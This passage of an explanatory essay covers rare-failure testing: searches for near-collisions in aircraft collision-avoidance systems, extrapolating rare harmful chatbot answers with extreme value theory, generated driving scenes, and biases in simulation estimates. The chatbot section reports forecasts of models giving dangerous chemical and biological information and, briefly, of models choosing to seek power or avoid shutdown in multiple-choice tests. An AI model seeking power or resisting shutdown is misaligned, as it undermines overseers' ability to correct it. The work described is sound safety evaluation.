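Lee and colleagues ran the search on 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. Few of the near-collisions had a single cause. In one, the two aircraft were turning towards each other and swapped altitudes during the five seconds a pilot took to react, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other.

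With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some exposed a coordination flaw that could not have appeared in tests with only two aircraft. The aircraft exchanged messages in pairs to settle which would climb and which would descend, and occasionally all three received contradictory messages. ACAS X then gave them all the same instruction, which left them at similar heights. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

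Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the program then steered towards it, so these percentages are not accident rates. An unsuccessful search does not prove that an encounter is safe, because the program may have missed a failure.

The method can also compare two systems by looking for events that cause one to fail but not the other. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. The opposite search found 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Many of these near-collisions were variations on the same encounter. The 28 came from only 10 starting positions, and the 39 came from 22. A developer could run the same comparison after each software update to look for combinations of conditions that the old version handled and the new one does not.

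### Extrapolating from the worst answers

Simulated traffic is of little help in testing a chatbot, which receives requests in ordinary language. But a developer can send a chatbot the same request many times and count how often it gives a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to predict failures that a small test would miss.

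They call the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. A request may produce a refusal nearly every time and still have a probability of 1 in 10,000. This makes a clean test more informative, because the developer learns how close each request came to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

score = −ln(−ln p)

and look only at the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with record waves and floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest score rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten scores and extend it.

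In this invented example, a developer tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% have at least a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) probability of failure, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) probability. The exponent has therefore shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Because the score changes in equal steps, the exponent shrinks by a third again each time the fraction of requests becomes ten times smaller.

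| Number of requests | Predicted probability for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

The test would probably have produced no harmful answer at all, yet it predicts that a large deployment will include requests that often succeed.

Many requests that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can together make one likely. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk.

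They tested the method on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores.

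The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method seems accurate enough to show a developer that a clean test is misleading, but not to certify that a model meets a strict limit.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions with varying background instructions. The forecast errors were small, but Jones and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently when it answers freely.

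The forecasts can be wrong for several reasons. The line is based on only ten scores, so a different sample can give a different line. The largest deployment in the experiments was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular model receives billions of requests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but in one application they found that their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further. They also assumed that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did, but attackers have good reason to send different ones.

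Extrapolation can also miss rare combinations, because the line can only extend a pattern already visible in the test results. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 combines two features that together make the model fail half the time, while either feature alone is harmless. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including no such request, in which case the ten highest scores give no evidence of the problem. A deployment of 100,000 requests would include about ten of them. Offshore engineers face the same risk when two conditions are more strongly linked in extreme storms than in the weather they have recorded.

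Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use after release and updating the forecast. This would shorten the extrapolation and help the developer notice when users change their behaviour.

### Generated scenes

A simulator can include only the rare combinations it can represent. Many simulators reconstruct roads that cars have already filmed, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) points out that these simulators have trouble with new or rapidly changing scenes. It proposes instead a world model, a neural network that generates what the car's sensors would record and responds to what the car does.

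Waymo announced such a model in February 2026. According to The Decoder, Waymo adapted it from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. By then, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and its software had covered billions of miles in simulation. A spokeswoman told TTNews that the company can now explore situations its fleet has never encountered. Examples in Waymo (2026) include snow in a tropical city, a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

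Waymo could, for instance, put a dark junction, heavy rain and a fire engine in one scene without waiting for a car to encounter all three at once. But someone still has to choose the scene. Flooded streets are much more common than elephants, yet the car that floodwater swept away in San Antonio was on the road two months after the announcement.

Generated scenes also do not indicate how often such events happen. People film and share unusual events more than ordinary ones, so the model's training videos do not show how often lorries block the road. A thousand generated blackouts can help measure how often the car fails in a blackout, but the number of blackouts per year has to come from another source.

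It is also hard to tell whether a simulated scene is physically accurate. Sun and colleagues found that in earlier world models, unrealistic behaviour and violations of physics became more common as a simulation went on. Newer models may have improved, but a simulated flood that looks convincing to a person could still reflect laser light incorrectly. If the simulator and the car's software learned from the same recordings, they may also have the same gaps, and the car would then pass tests that omit the conditions it cannot recognise.

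### What every estimate inherits

*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) argues that rare-event simulation often relies on simplified random models, which can make it less realistic. This problem affects estimates of both how often each condition occurs and what the system does when it occurs.

In the importance-sampling example, suppose the engineer wrongly treats the storm, the dark lights and the lost link as independent. Their estimated joint probability falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion. Nothing in the simulation would reveal the mistake, because the trips and the 50 crashes are the same as before. But each crash now has a weight of 0.000000002, so the estimate drops from one crash per million hours to one per 100 billion.

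Now suppose the frequencies are right but the simulated rain is too easy to see through, so the car crashes in 1% of those hours in simulation but would crash in 3% of them in reality. With 10,000 simulated trips, the statistical uncertainty is about ±28% of the estimate. With a million trips it shrinks to about ±3%, but the estimate is still a third of the true rate because running more trips doesn't make the simulated rain more realistic.

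Errors can also make a system look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues' simulation left out the early warnings that tell pilots about nearby aircraft, so sudden manoeuvres into another aircraft's path were probably even rarer than in the simulation. On the other hand, it assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a short delay.

One reply is to compare the simulation with reality. Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled real records. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. This agreement is reassuring about human traffic, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had tuned the simulator to crash statistics. It is also little evidence of how people behave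 around a robotaxi that has stopped at a dark junction. A stricter check would be to predict something measurable, such as how often the cars will brake hard next month in a city whose data was not used for tuning.

Defenders of simulation can also point out that road testing depends on the same assumption about frequencies. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles are evidence about future miles only if the weather, the roads and the other drivers stay much the same. A company that did all its testing in a desert could meet the standard without encountering a flood. In a simulation, the assumed frequencies are at least written down, so others can dispute them.

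An engineer who keeps the results for each condition can also recalculate the weights in seconds, without rerunning the simulation, and report a range of crash rates instead of a single rate. If nobody knows whether the storm combination occurs once in 10,000 hours or once in 100,000, the taxi crashes between once in a million hours and once in 10 million. Recalculating the weights does not correct for conditions that the simulator leaves out, or for errors in how it represents the car.

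Simulation has some uses even when its errors are large. The fault at the roundabouts and the contradictory messages among three aircraft were worth fixing however often they would have occurred, and engineers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on a test track. Comparing two versions of a system in the same simulator is also more reliable than estimating the failure rate of either, because many of the simulator's errors affect both versions and cancel out. The errors do not cancel if the new version relies more on something the simulator gets wrong, such as a camera whose view is always clear in simulation.

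An absolute limit, such as the one in the flood requirement, is the hardest kind to verify with these methods. Simulation could supply much of the evidence about how often a car fails to stop for a flood, provided that tests with real water show detection distances and braking similar to those in the simulation. It cannot show how often cars encounter floods.
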